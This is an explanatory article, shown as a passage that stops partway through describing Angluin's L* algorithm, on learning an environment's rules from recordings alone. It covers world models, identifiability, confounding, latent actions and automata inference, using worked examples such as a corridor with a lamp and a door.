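# Inferring the hidden rules of an environment from observation alone

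## What it means to infer an environment's rules by watching

Inferring an environment's rules from observation means working out, from recordings alone, how the environment changes from one moment to the next and what actions do in it. The recordings may be video, game logs or the logged movements of a robot arm. The observer has no copy of the rules and cannot try out actions to see what happens. Control engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted to automate industrial processes for which nobody had reliable equations. The problem has returned on a much larger scale with neural networks that learn from internet video, because video is plentiful while trial and error with a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. If the inferred rules are accurate enough, an agent can practise in a simulation based on them, and engineers can test it there, before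 it acts in the real environment.

### A corridor, a lamp and a door

A very small world is enough to show what inferring rules by watching involves. A token moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. At each step, a player chooses left, right or push. Left and right move the token one cell unless an end wall blocks it, and push leaves it in place. A step counter that cycles through 0, 1 and 2 flips a lamp every third step, whatever the player does. A door beside cell 4 opens only when the player pushes with the token at cell 4 and the lamp on, and it then stays open.

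A camera films the token, the lamp and the door, but not the counter. The players on film push only when the lamp is on. A short stretch of play looks like this:

| Time | Token | Lamp | Door | Counter (not on film) | Action taken next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 2 | off | closed | 0 | right |
| 1 | cell 3 | off | closed | 1 | right |
| 2 | cell 4 | off | closed | 2 | right |
| 3 | cell 5 | on | closed | 0 | left |
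| 4 | cell 4 | on | closed | 1 | push |
| 5 | cell 4 | on | open | 2 | (film ends) |

At time 2 the player is already at the door, but the lamp is off, so the player steps to cell 5 and comes back.

The corridor and everything in it make up the *environment*. Its *state* is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next, here the token's cell, the lamp, the door and the counter. There are 60 possible states (5 × 2 × 2 × 3). An *observation* is the part of the state recorded at one moment, here a video frame. Since the frame leaves out the counter, there are only 20 different frames, each compatible with three states. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of observations, with or without the actions taken, such as the table without its counter column. A viewer without the action column could still infer most of the actions from the way the token moves, but when the token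 stays in cell 5, the player may have pushed or walked into the wall.

The players follow a *policy*, which is any rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Theirs is roughly "go to cell 4 and push when the lamp is on". The film shows the players' policy mixed together with the corridor's own rules, and much of the difficulty of learning from film is telling them apart.

For a learner who can only watch, these trajectories are *passive data*, meaning recordings of actions the learner did not choose. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that explore, makes the same distinction between learning rules from evidence that somebody else fixed beforehand and settings where the agent can construct its own probes. Passive data can leave some rules unresolved. In an experiment with five hidden rules in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), passive observation never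 resolved two of them within its step budget, because random play rarely reached the situations where those rules made a difference.

What the learner is after is the *transition rule*, the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action:

$$s' = f(s, a)$$

For the corridor, it fits in four lines. Let $x$ be the token's cell, $\ell$ the lamp (1 for on), $d$ the door (1 for open) and $c$ the counter. A prime marks the value one step later.

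- Token: $x' = \max(1, x-1)$ for left, $\min(5, x+1)$ for right, and $x$ for push.
- Counter: $c' = (c+1) \bmod 3$.
- Lamp: $\ell' = 1-\ell$ if $c = 2$, and $\ell' = \ell$ otherwise.
- Door: $d' = 1$ if $d = 1$ already, or if $a$ is push, $x = 4$ and $\ell = 1$. Otherwise $d' = 0$.

All of these together are the corridor's *dynamics*. When chance plays a part, the rule gives the probability of each possible next state, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, rather than a single next state. If the door jammed on one push in ten, a push at cell 4 with the lamp on would open the door with probability 0.9. A rule without chance is the special case in which one next state has probability 1.

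Some apparent chance comes only from what the camera misses. A viewer who sees a single frame cannot tell where the counter stands, and if its three values are equally likely, the lamp will seem to flip with probability one third. There is nothing random about the lamp. Any four consecutive frames cover three steps, exactly one of which contains a flip, so a viewer who has seen four frames can count from there and predict the lamp perfectly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the general form. The learner predicts the next observation $o_{t+1}$ from the action $a_t$ and the history $h_t$, meaning all observations and earlier actions up to time $t$:

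$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The correct value is an average over every state that the history leaves open, weighted by how probable each one is.

Much of the literature also uses "state" for the summary of past observations that a network builds. Zhu keeps the two apart because the state belongs to the environment and the summary to the learner, and they need not correspond one to one. Many video generators have no separate summary. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as using the stored sequence of past frames as the state, which takes more memory as the video gets longer.

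A *world model* is a learned predictor of how the environment changes, usually given an action. As Zhu complains, people use the term loosely, for anything from a video generator to a model that outputs actions as well as predictions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, uses a stricter definition than most. It requires the model's output to support something like control, planning or evaluation, so generating plausible video is not enough. A *rollout* is the sequence of states produced by feeding each predicted state back into the model to predict the next. A *learned simulator* is a world model that stands in for the real environment to train, plan for or test an agent.

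### Three goals that are easy to confuse

People who claim to have learned an environment's rules from video may mean that their model predicts the next frame, that it predicts what an action would do, or that they can state the rules in a form a person can read. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

Predicting the next frame requires only the film. The model estimates $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t})$, the odds of each next observation given those so far, and no action appears in it. But the players' actions still shaped the film, so the model learns the corridor and the players' habits in one lump. Writing $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ for the probability that the filmed players choose action $a$ after history $h_t$, the odds of the next frame are

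$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a)$$

Suppose the players push nine times in ten when they stand in cell 4 with the lamp on and the door closed. The best possible next-frame predictor gives the door a 90 per cent chance of opening, although the door's rule is deterministic. If new players push only half the time, the prediction is wrong, even though the corridor itself has not changed. Zhu rates such models as limited for planning and control because they average over recorded behaviour in this way. They are good for generating video and for forecasting scenes in which everybody behaves as before. They are also a useful starting point, because a model trained on a lot of unlabelled video may need fewer recordings with actions attached when it is later trained to respond to them. Text prompts make it harder to tell what a model has learned. Wang and colleagues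 point out that an apple may fall in a generated clip because the model has captured the physics of the scene or simply because the prompt specified a falling apple.

Planning requires predicting what an action would do, which means estimating $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ for any action, including those the players would not have taken. In the standard procedure, which engineers call model predictive control, a planner runs a rollout for each of many candidate action sequences, picks the one with the best predicted result, carries out only its first action, and then replans from the new observation. Take the corridor at time 2 in the table, with the token in cell 4, the lamp off and the counter at 2. There are nine possible sequences of two actions, and under the true rule only "push, push" opens the door. The first push does nothing to the door, but the lamp comes on after that step, so the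 second push works. This opens the door one step sooner than the player did in the recording. However, the recording never shows a push while the lamp is off, so a learned model's prediction for the first push rests on something other than data. The same kind of model can supply simulated experience for training a policy by *reinforcement learning* (trial and error towards a reward), and it can be used to test an existing policy. In all these uses, the model has to be right about the actions that the planner or policy will actually try, which may not be in the recording.

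A rule that a person can read is useful for other reasons: somebody can check it, argue with it, correct one line of it and apply it to a new case. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud while they play unfamiliar games, writes a world model as a list of mechanisms, each with a condition and an update to some part of the state. The four lines for the corridor have that form. A table with an entry for each combination of the 60 states and three actions would need 180 entries and would be useless in a corridor of fifty cells, where the four lines need only one number changed. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) likewise prompts its language model for the shortest rule consistent with the data and warns it that a rule containing a fragment of one layout will break on the next. *Memento 3* (2026), an agent that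 learns games by playing them, keeps its hypothesis as both a rulebook in ordinary language and a program that runs, with the rulebook precise enough to constrain the code.

Someone who knows the full rule can compute what any action would do, and can then use the players' policy to compute the probability of the next frame. Inferring the effects of actions from frame probabilities, or the full rule from those effects, takes extra assumptions or data. A readable rule can also be false, and a planner would then do better with an opaque network that correctly predicts what the door does.

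### Where the methods came from

Engineers have studied this problem the longest, under the name *system identification*. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* traces the term to a 1956 paper by Lotfi Zadeh. His *System Identification* describes the task as something like the inverse of simulation, since it works back from data to the rules that produced them. Gevers's *A Personal View on the Development of System Identification* dates the field's birth in control engineering to 1965, when two papers set out the approaches that dominated the next forty years. In a typical early problem, engineers assumed that the next state was a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise, and estimated the weights from logged trajectories.

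The more lasting lesson from that field is about what counts as success. Gevers recalls that until the late 1970s nearly everybody was searching for the "true system" and asking whether the estimates would converge to it. Around 1978 some researchers began to look instead for the best approximation within a chosen class of models. During the 1980s the question became which approximation is best for a given use, and which experiment and fitting criterion suit that use. Ljung gives the statistical reason for aiming at an approximation. A more flexible class of models can come closer to the truth but also fits more of the noise, so with a finite recording the most accurate model usually comes from a class too simple to contain the truth. His advice is to "not strive for the truth, but for reasonable approximations". That is sound for a controller that keeps a plant near its usual operating point,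 but less reassuring for the corridor, where a model could be an excellent approximation to everything on film and still be wrong about what a push does in the dark.

Computer scientists studied the discrete version of the problem as *automata inference*. An automaton here is a machine with a finite number of states that moves between them in response to inputs. The corridor is an automaton with 60 states. The review article *Model Learning* traces the problem back to Edward Moore in 1956 and distinguishes active from passive methods. In active methods, the learner chooses which inputs to feed the machine and can build a model of its full behaviour. A model learned passively is built from runs that have already happened and covers those runs.

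In *model-based reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a predictive model of its environment and uses it to choose actions or improve its policy, whereas a model-free agent learns what to do directly from experience. Richard Sutton was working on such learned models by 1991, and *From Perception to Action* (2026) follows that line of work to the present. *Representation World Model* (2026) dates the modern version to 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber compressed observations into a small internal code and predicted in that code instead of in pixels. PlaNet (2019) and the Dreamer systems (2020 to 2025) showed that such a model could support control from images. MuZero (2020) learned only what its planning needed, without having to reconstruct the observations. These agents mostly gathered their own data, so a wrong prediction could lead them to experience that would correct it, but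 a learner with only a recording can't correct its predictions this way.

The video-trained models of 2024 to 2026 gave that up in exchange for scale. Some, like OpenAI's Sora (2024), generate video from a prompt and take no actions as input. Google DeepMind's Genie, from the same year, does take actions, although it learned from internet video with no record of actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists Genie's parts: a component that turns video into tokens, a model that predicts the next tokens, and an interface of *latent actions*, which are codes for the unrecorded actions, inferred from the change between two observations. On the corridor film, such a system might end up with three codes, for "moved left", "moved right" and "stayed", and the code for "stayed" would cover both pushes and bumps into the wall. Zhu notes that matching such codes to commands a real agent can execute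 is a further problem.

Later versions generated worlds that a person can walk around in. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 that December as a possible source of endless new worlds for training and evaluating agents. Genie 3 followed in 2025 and, according to the keynote abstract for NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, ran in real time at 24 frames a second and stayed consistent for minutes. Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, announced on 18 November 2026 that some paying subscribers could use Genie 4. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, again lists training and testing agents as a purpose. It also lists limits: around a minute of continuous interaction, and objects that can shift or drift as a session goes on. For example, a door that a player opened might be closed or missing when the camera returns to it.

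## Checking what a recording can and cannot settle

An engineer can fit a model to almost any set of recordings, and it will usually predict well on similar recordings held back for testing. Good predictions are weak evidence that the model's rules are right, because a model with different rules might have predicted equally well. Whether such a model exists depends on how the recordings came about, and an engineer can learn a good deal about that before fitting anything.

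A question about an environment is *identifiable* if the recordings determine the answer in principle, meaning that no environment with a different answer would produce the same recordings with the same frequencies. In symbols, let $p_M$ be the probabilities of all possible recordings when the environment is $M$, and let $q(M)$ be the answer to the question in that environment. The question is identifiable if, for every two environments under consideration,

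$$p_M = p_{M'} \;\Rightarrow\; q(M) = q(M')$$

Unidentifiability is a separate problem from having too little data, because $p_M$ stands for an unlimited supply of recordings. More film of the same players doing the same things won't make an unidentifiable question identifiable. Assuming that the rival environments are ruled out can, but then the answer is only as reliable as the assumption. Usually some questions are identifiable and others aren't. For example, the corridor film is enough to determine when the lamp flips, but not what a push does in the dark.

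Four things commonly make a question unidentifiable: nobody in the recording tried the action in the relevant state, the people recorded reacted to something the camera missed, the recording leaves out the actions, or it leaves out part of the state.

### Combinations that nobody tried

The corridor players push only when the lamp is on, so the film fits both "a push at cell 4 opens the door" and "a push at cell 4 opens the door if the lamp is on". A preference for short rules would favor the first, which is false. Stranger rules fit too. Even if the players had pushed in all five cells whenever the lamp was on, the film would not show what a push in the dark does to a closed door. In each cell, such a push could open the door or leave it closed, so $2^5 = 32$ door rules would be possible, counting only those that ignore the hidden counter.

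*Coverage* is how much of the range of states and actions the recordings include. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that recordings do not in general determine what actions do, and gives missing coverage as one of two separate reasons. In the proof, a demonstrator always chooses action 0 and always gets outcome 0. In one environment action 1 would also have given 0, and in another it would have given 1. Both environments produce identical recordings, so no method can tell them apart. *Positivity* excludes this case by requiring that $p(a \mid h) > 0$ for every history $h$ and action $a$ that the model will have to deal with.

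Poor coverage is easy to miss because a recording can contain every individual value but lack some combinations of them. The corridor film has many frames with the lamp off, many pushes and many visits to cell 4, but never all three together. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around gaps of this kind. In one of their base tasks, Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target position, so when the agent is far from the block, the recordings nearly always show it heading towards the block. The test task, Avoid-T, uses the same environment but requires the agent to steer clear of the block. All the positions and actions in Avoid-T occur in the Push-T recordings, but many of the combinations are rare there. World models trained from images on Push-T did badly on Avoid-T.

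The images caused some of the trouble. When the models received the true state instead, planning remained effective in Avoid-T and the other tasks without contact, but it still got worse in every task that required touching an object. Prediction error in those tasks often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000. This fits what one would expect, since moving through empty space works much the same everywhere, while the effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the block.

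Coverage also comes in degrees. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, analyse an environment in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state $z$ and the action $a$, plus noise:

$$z' = Az + Ba + \text{noise}$$

The demonstrator's action in state $z$ is $Kz$, for some fixed $K$, plus a random part with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma = 0$, the next state is $(A + BK)z$ on average, so the recordings determine only the sum $A + BK$. In one dimension with $K = 1$ and a sum of 0.9, the action may have no effect ($A = 0.9$, $B = 0$), or it may contribute more than half of the sum ($A = 0.4$, $B = 0.5$).

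With any $\sigma$ above zero, unlimited data separate $A$ from $B$, but a small $\sigma$ separates them poorly. The paper proves that a predictor can have a mean squared error of $\delta$ on the demonstrator's own actions, beyond the unavoidable noise, and an error of $\delta/\sigma^2$ on actions that vary with a standard deviation of 1. For $\sigma = 0.1$ the second error is a hundred times the first. Training does little to exclude this bad case, though many models will do better. In the accompanying simulations, the error on alternative actions was large at $\sigma = 0$ and fell as $\sigma$ rose, while the overall spread of the actions stayed the same. A histogram of the logged actions would not have revealed the problem, because the error depends on how much the action varies *once the state is fixed*.

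New recordings of the missing combinations remove the problem, and sometimes very few are needed. In one of Yu's examples, a single trial of the untried action settles which environment it is. Without new recordings, one has to assume something about the environment's structure. Nam and colleagues describe a helpful assumption, that each part of the next state depends on only a few variables. The recordings then only have to cover the combinations of those few variables and can miss most combinations of all the variables. In the corridor, the token's next cell depends only on its present cell and the action, which have 15 combinations. If one assumes that the lamp, door and counter don't influence the token, a film that covers all 15 settles how the token moves in all 180 combinations of state and action. The assumption doesn't help with the door, because the door's rule does depend on the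 lamp.

### Cues that the camera missed

Full coverage is still not enough if the people recorded were reacting to something that isn't in the recording. Suppose a car's log contains the road, the speed and the braking, but not whether a pedestrian at the kerb looks ready to cross, which the driver can see. The table covers 200 invented approaches that look identical in the log. Each entry shows how many times the pedestrian stepped out.

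| | Driver brakes | Driver does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian looks ready to cross | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Pedestrian does not | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

Nine in ten pedestrians who look ready to step out do so, as do one in ten of the others, whether or not the driver brakes. But the log doesn't record who looked ready, only that the pedestrian stepped out in 74 of the 100 approaches with braking and 26 of the 100 without. A model fitted to this log will predict that braking makes pedestrians more likely to step out, and a planner that uses the model to keep the road clear will avoid braking.

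The usual notation for the difference comes from research on causality. Writing $\text{do}(a)$ means that somebody sets the action to $a$ from outside, whatever the driver would have chosen, and changes nothing else. So $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is how often $s'$ followed when the driver happened to choose $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s, \text{do}(a))$ is how often it would follow if somebody imposed $a$ every time. With $z$ for the unrecorded cue,

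$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_z p(z \mid s, a)\, p(s' \mid s, a, z)$$

$$p(s' \mid s, \text{do}(a)) = \sum_z p(z \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a, z)$$

The two calculations differ only in their weights. The pedestrian looked ready in 80 per cent of the approaches in which the driver braked, which gives $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The pedestrian looked ready in 50 per cent of all approaches, which gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. For not braking, the same calculations give 0.26 and 0.5. Imposed braking thus has no effect on the pedestrian, although braking appears to have an effect of 48 percentage points in the log. This distortion is called *confounding*, and it occurs because something unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome.

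No analysis of the log alone can detect it, because the same log could come from a town where braking does encourage pedestrians to step out. In that town, 74 per cent would step out after braking and 26 per cent otherwise, regardless of how they look. Yu's second reason for non-identification is an extreme version of this. A hidden coin lands 0 or 1, and the demonstrator copies it. In the first environment the outcome always matches the action, and in the second it always matches the coin. Either way, half the recordings show action 0 with outcome 0 and half show action 1 with outcome 1. Imposing action 1 would give outcome 1 every time in the first environment but only half the time in the second. Poor coverage is not the cause, since both actions are common in the recordings.

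When can one read the effect of an action straight off the recordings? Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, a paper about robots that handle objects, give sufficient conditions for

$$p(s' \mid h, a) = p(s' \mid h, \text{do}(a))$$

where $h$ is the whole recorded history before the action. Positivity is one of them. Another is consistency, which requires that an action has the same result whether the demonstrator chose it or somebody imposed it. A third, modularity, requires that imposing the action leaves the environment's other rules as they were. The condition most likely to fail in practice is the absence of hidden confounding. It holds if the demonstrator chose the action using only $h$ and chance, since then, for anyone who knows $h$, the choice of action carries no further information about the hidden circumstances. The two sets of weights in the formulas above become equal.

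A hidden variable doesn't bias the comparison between actions if the demonstrator didn't know it either. For example, if nobody at the controls knew how heavy a block was, the missing mass only makes predictions less certain. Logs from an automatic controller that reads only logged inputs are therefore fairly safe from this bias. Logs from human drivers, or from people who steer a robot while standing next to it, are much less safe because these people can see and hear more than the sensors record.

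Yang and colleagues list four remedies: taking random actions, logging what the demonstrator could see, modelling the hidden variable explicitly, and using *proxies*, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies to recover the expected reward from logged states, actions and rewards. The method relies on the further assumption that the proxies satisfy certain invertibility conditions, which roughly means that they reflect the unrecorded context closely enough for someone to infer it from them.

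A more cautious option is to compute the worst case over all the environments that fit the log. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this to get a lower bound on the chance that a policy reaches its goal. The same reasoning applies to the pedestrians. If the driver had been made to brake in all 200 approaches, the 100 in which the driver braked anyway would have turned out as they did, with 74 pedestrians stepping out. The log doesn't show what would have happened with braking in the other 100, so the total could be anywhere from 74 to 174, or 37 to 87 per cent. Without braking, the range is 13 to 63 per cent. Because the ranges overlap, the log alone doesn't show whether braking makes pedestrians more or less likely to step out.

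Yang and colleagues prove that even without confounding, recordings determine how often each outcome follows each action, but not how the outcomes of different actions are related in a single case. Suppose half the pedestrians step out when braking is imposed, and half step out when it isn't. Braking might have no effect on anyone, or it might stop everyone who would otherwise have stepped out and cause everyone else to step out. The averages would be the same either way. Working out whether a different action would have prevented a particular accident therefore requires assumptions about the mechanism, however good the data are.

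### Actions missing from the record

Most video on the internet has no record of actions. A viewer can sometimes infer them, but two actions can produce the same visible change, as a push at cell 5 and a bump into the wall do in the corridor. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) compares inferring actions to recovering $u$ from $u^2$, since 1 and −1 have the same square. If the environment also changes by chance, the viewer may not even be able to tell whether anybody acted.

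Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, uses the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The set may be broken, or somebody off camera may have a remote control. Put numbers on it and say that the channel changes in 40 per cent of the minutes. Let $q_1$ be the chance of a change in a minute when the viewer presses the button, $q_0$ the chance when the viewer doesn't, and $\pi$ the share of minutes with a press. The video establishes only that

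$$\pi q_1 + (1 - \pi)\, q_0 = 0.4$$

A faulty set fits the recording, with $q_0 = q_1 = 0.4$. So does a perfect remote control that the viewer presses 40 per cent of the time, with $q_0 = 0$ and $q_1 = 1$. One demonstrator never suffices, essentially because we observe only an average, and a weaker effect with different habits can give the same average as a stronger one. In Schur's proof, two next observations are equally likely. This is consistent with two equally common actions that each fully determine the observation, or that each only shift the odds to three to one, in opposite directions.

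Schur's proposal is to use several demonstrators and to keep track of who is who. If $e$ is the demonstrator and $\pi_e(a \mid o)$ is how often $e$ takes action $a$ on seeing $o$, then

$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_a p(o' \mid o, a)\, \pi_e(a \mid o)$$

We can measure the left side for each demonstrator. The first factor on the right has no $e$ because of the key assumption, called the *exclusion restriction*, that the demonstrator's identity affects the next observation only through the action. With televisions, this means that all viewers have the same model in the same condition.

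Now add a second viewer, whose channel changes in 70 per cent of the minutes.

| Explanation | Change without a press ($q_0$) | Change with a press ($q_1$) | First viewer presses | Second viewer presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty set | 40% | 40% | any share | cannot fit |
| Perfect remote | 0% | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Worn remote | 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Weak remote | 40% | 70% | never | always |

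The second viewer rules out a faulty set, since a fault would affect both viewers equally. The effect of a press could still be anywhere from 30 to 100 percentage points.

Schur's theorem closes this gap with a criterion that selects, among all the ways of unmixing the data, the one in which the actions' effects are least spread out. This is the one with the smallest determinant $\det(T^\top T)$, where each column of $T$ lists the probabilities of the next observations under one action. The selection is correct, up to the names of the actions, if the actions have distinguishable effects and the demonstrators' policies are "sufficiently scattered". In the television example the determinant is $(q_1 - q_0)^2$, so the criterion selects the smallest possible effect, the weak remote in the last row, which is badly wrong if the remote is in fact perfect.

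So the theorem depends heavily on what "sufficiently scattered" means. Schur explains it informally as demonstrators who put meaningfully different weights on the actions, which the two viewers seem to do. The formal condition is stricter. Write each demonstrator's policy as a list of $k$ action probabilities. Combining these lists with weights of zero or more must yield every point $x$ that satisfies

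$$x_1 + \dots + x_k \ge \sqrt{k-1}\;\lVert x \rVert$$

For two actions, the requirement is $x_1 + x_2 \ge \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, which holds for every pair of non-negative numbers. The policies can produce all such pairs only if one of them is $(1, 0)$ and another is $(0, 1)$. This means that one viewer must always press and another must never press in every state for which we want the answer.

Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) support this in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, a study of the underlying mathematics. In their analysis, the case of two components reduces to the strictest form of the condition, in which some data points are pure examples of each component. With more than two actions, no demonstrator has to take only one action, but each of $k$ actions still needs at least $k-1$ demonstrators who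 never take it. They also point out that with three or more components, arbitrarily small errors in the measured frequencies can greatly change the answer under the plain condition. Because every real recording is finite, the measured frequencies will always have such errors.

The data also can't confirm the condition, because it concerns the demonstrators' hidden habits. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), a tutorial on the same mathematics, says that conditions checkable from the data would be preferable but are very hard to find. Outside knowledge can partly make up for this. For instance, footage of the same television in an empty room would serve as the viewer who never presses. Even without such knowledge, the difference between the highest and lowest rates, here 30 points, is a valid lower bound on the effect of a press, as long as there are only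 two actions and the exclusion restriction holds. Schur sketches a training procedure based on the theorem but reports no tests of it.

Identifying actions only "up to their names" can also cause problems. The method would find two rates of change but not which one belongs to pressing, and it might assign the names differently in different states. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives an example in which code 1 means "left" in one state and "right" in another. Schur proves that if effects vary smoothly over a connected range of observations, the same naming holds throughout, so a few labelled actions are enough to determine it. The corridor's 20 frames are separate points with no smooth path between them, so each would need its own labels.

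Lachapelle proves a different result that doesn't require knowing who the demonstrators are. It assumes that the environment is deterministic, that effects vary smoothly with the state, and that different actions always have different effects. The states in which each action occurs must also form one connected region, and the regions for any two actions must overlap. In a deterministic environment, any difference in outcome from the same starting point must come from the action, so the puzzle of the faulty television can't arise. Real video rarely meets these conditions. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) show for a simple linear model that the standard training objective makes inferred actions absorb background changes unrelated to the agent. For example, a code meant for "the arm moved left" may partly encode a person walking past behind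 it.

### State missing from the record

The corridor's step counter never appears on film, but this causes little trouble because a viewer can work out its value from a few consecutive frames of the lamp. Hidden state like this can be recovered from the history as long as different hidden values eventually look different on film. If nobody ever pushes a block, the recording contains no evidence of its mass, and only new recordings or another sensor would reveal it.

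Even if a hidden variable can be recovered from a recording, its exact form may remain uncertain. Instead of a counter that flips the lamp every third step, the corridor might contain a six-step clock that keeps the lamp off for three steps and on for three, and the film would be identical. The two mechanisms would behave differently if somebody switched the lamp by hand, but the players can't do that, so assuming either mechanism gives the same predictions about the results of their actions.

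Missing state is a more serious problem when the people on film know about it, because it is then a confounder. Suppose the players have worked out the lamp's rhythm, and that in cell 3 with the lamp off they step right only when the lamp is about to come on. A model given a single frame will learn that stepping right from there turns the lamp on, because the lamp came on after every such step. If somebody imposed the step at random moments, the lamp would come on one time in three. Giving the model the full history fixes this, because the players' cue was in the earlier frames. An engineer who shortens the history to save memory may therefore introduce confounding that the recordings didn't have.

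A related problem is that a frame of pixels may contain the whole state in scrambled form. In the linear setting described earlier, Zhang and colleagues prove that a network trained to predict its own compressed code can recover the state up to a rotation if every part of the state is predictable enough. If $\lambda$ is the share of a component's variance that the present state and action predict, the smallest $\lambda$ must exceed the square of the largest. Shares of 0.9 and 0.85 meet this condition, because $0.85 > 0.81$, but the proof gives no guarantee for shares of 0.9 and 0.5. In their simulations the error changed gradually across this threshold, so missing it narrowly added little error. Recovery also depends on the demonstrator's habits. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, found that the state of a simulated system called Reacher was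 identifiable when their samples spread evenly over its states, but not when they came from a policy pursuing goals, which kept the system in a small part of its range.

### A checklist before fitting

1. List the states and actions that the finished model will have to handle, including those that a planner might try and the demonstrators didn't.

2. Compare that list with the recordings, first one variable at a time and then with state and action joined together. Nam and colleagues use three tests for single variables or small groups: whether every new value lies within the recorded range, whether at least 95 per cent of new values are no further from the recorded average than 99 per cent of the recorded ones (scaling distance by the spread of the data), and whether at least 95 per cent fall where the recordings are reasonably dense. They then repeat the density test on the joined data.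 A dataset that passes separately and fails jointly has the corridor's problem.

3. Predict the recorded action from the recorded history and look at what remains unexplained. If almost nothing does, the recordings contain little information about alternatives.

4. Ask the demonstrators, or whoever built the controller, what they could see, hear or know when they chose their actions. Anything on that list that is missing from the log and could affect the outcome is a possible confounder. If it can't be added to the log, compute the range of effects that would fit.

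5. If the actions are missing, find out whether the recordings identify the demonstrators, whether all of them faced the same environment, and whether there is independent reason to think that some never took a given action. Set aside a budget for labelling a few actions.

6. Check whether longer histories improve prediction. If they do, a single observation doesn't contain the whole state.

7. Try to write down a second set of rules that fits every recording and gives a different answer to a question that matters. If that is possible, mark the question as open before training starts, because a good score on held-back recordings won't close it.

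## Deciding whether watching is enough or experiments are needed

By pushing once in the dark, a learner could settle a question about the corridor that no amount of film of the same players would settle. But experiments take time, and in a car or a chemical plant they can injure people, so an engineer needs some idea of how much a learner gains by choosing its own actions. For small machines with discrete states, there are exact answers, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s.

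### Learning from a fixed set of examples

These results concern finite automata, and the corridor is one. Each automaton has one start state, and some of its states are marked as *accepting*. A *word* is a sequence of inputs. The automaton accepts a word if those inputs take it from the start state to an accepting state, and its *language* is the set of all words it accepts. In the corridor, the inputs are left, right and push (l, r and p), and we can call a state accepting if the door is open. The short recording of the corridor gives six labelled words, one per frame. The empty word, r, rr, rrr and rrrl leave the door closed, and rrrlp opens it.

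Some recordings contain only accepted words, like a collection of clips that all end with the door open. Gold (1967), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, studied a learner that sees only accepted words, each of which eventually appears, and revises its guess after every one. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct guess for good. Gold proved that no method succeeds for all the languages of finite automata. If a method works for every finite language, we can make it change its guess forever. We show it one word repeatedly until it guesses the language containing just that word, which it must eventually do because that could be the whole language. Then we add another word, wait until it guesses the enlarged language, and continue through all possible words. The true language is then "every word", which a one-state automaton accepts, but the method never settles on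 it. Guessing "every word" from the start doesn't help either, because if that guess is wrong, no accepted word will ever contradict it.

One solution is to restrict the candidates in advance. Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with such a restriction if nobody tells them which sentences are wrong. Another is to record failures too. If every word eventually appears with its label, a learner can list all automata from the smallest upwards and always guess the first one that fits the examples so far. Each wrong automaton listed before the right one eventually contradicts an example, so the learner eventually stops changing its guess. However, the learner can't tell when it has reached that point, and real recordings leave out most words.

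Computing time is a separate obstacle. Many automata fit any finite set of examples, including one that just stores them, so the smallest is a natural choice. In 1978 Gold proved that finding it is *NP-hard*, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. His proof was for machines that emit an output at each step, and later proofs cover machines that accept or reject. The problem remains NP-hard even if the data are a single long recording with a label at every step. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin showed that it becomes easy when the examples include every word up to some length, but with three inputs there are 88,573 words of at most ten steps. The hardness results describe worst cases, and practical methods often do well. But the smallest automaton may also be false, as with the simplest door rule that fits the corridor film, which leaves out the lamp.

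### Learning by asking

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, $L^*$, avoids the search for a smallest fit by letting the learner ask two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether the automaton accepts a particular word. In the corridor, this is an experiment in which the learner starts again, carries out the actions in the word, and sees whether the door is open. The query "rrp", for example, is the missing push in the dark. An *equivalence query* asks whether a complete hypothesis is correct, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a *counterexample*, a word that the hypothesis gets wrong.

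Lecture notes from the University of Oxford, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, describe a version of $L^*$ that keeps two lists. *Access words* lead to states that the learner knows to be different, and *test words* tell those states apart. The algorithm goes like this:

1. Begin with only the empty word in both lists.
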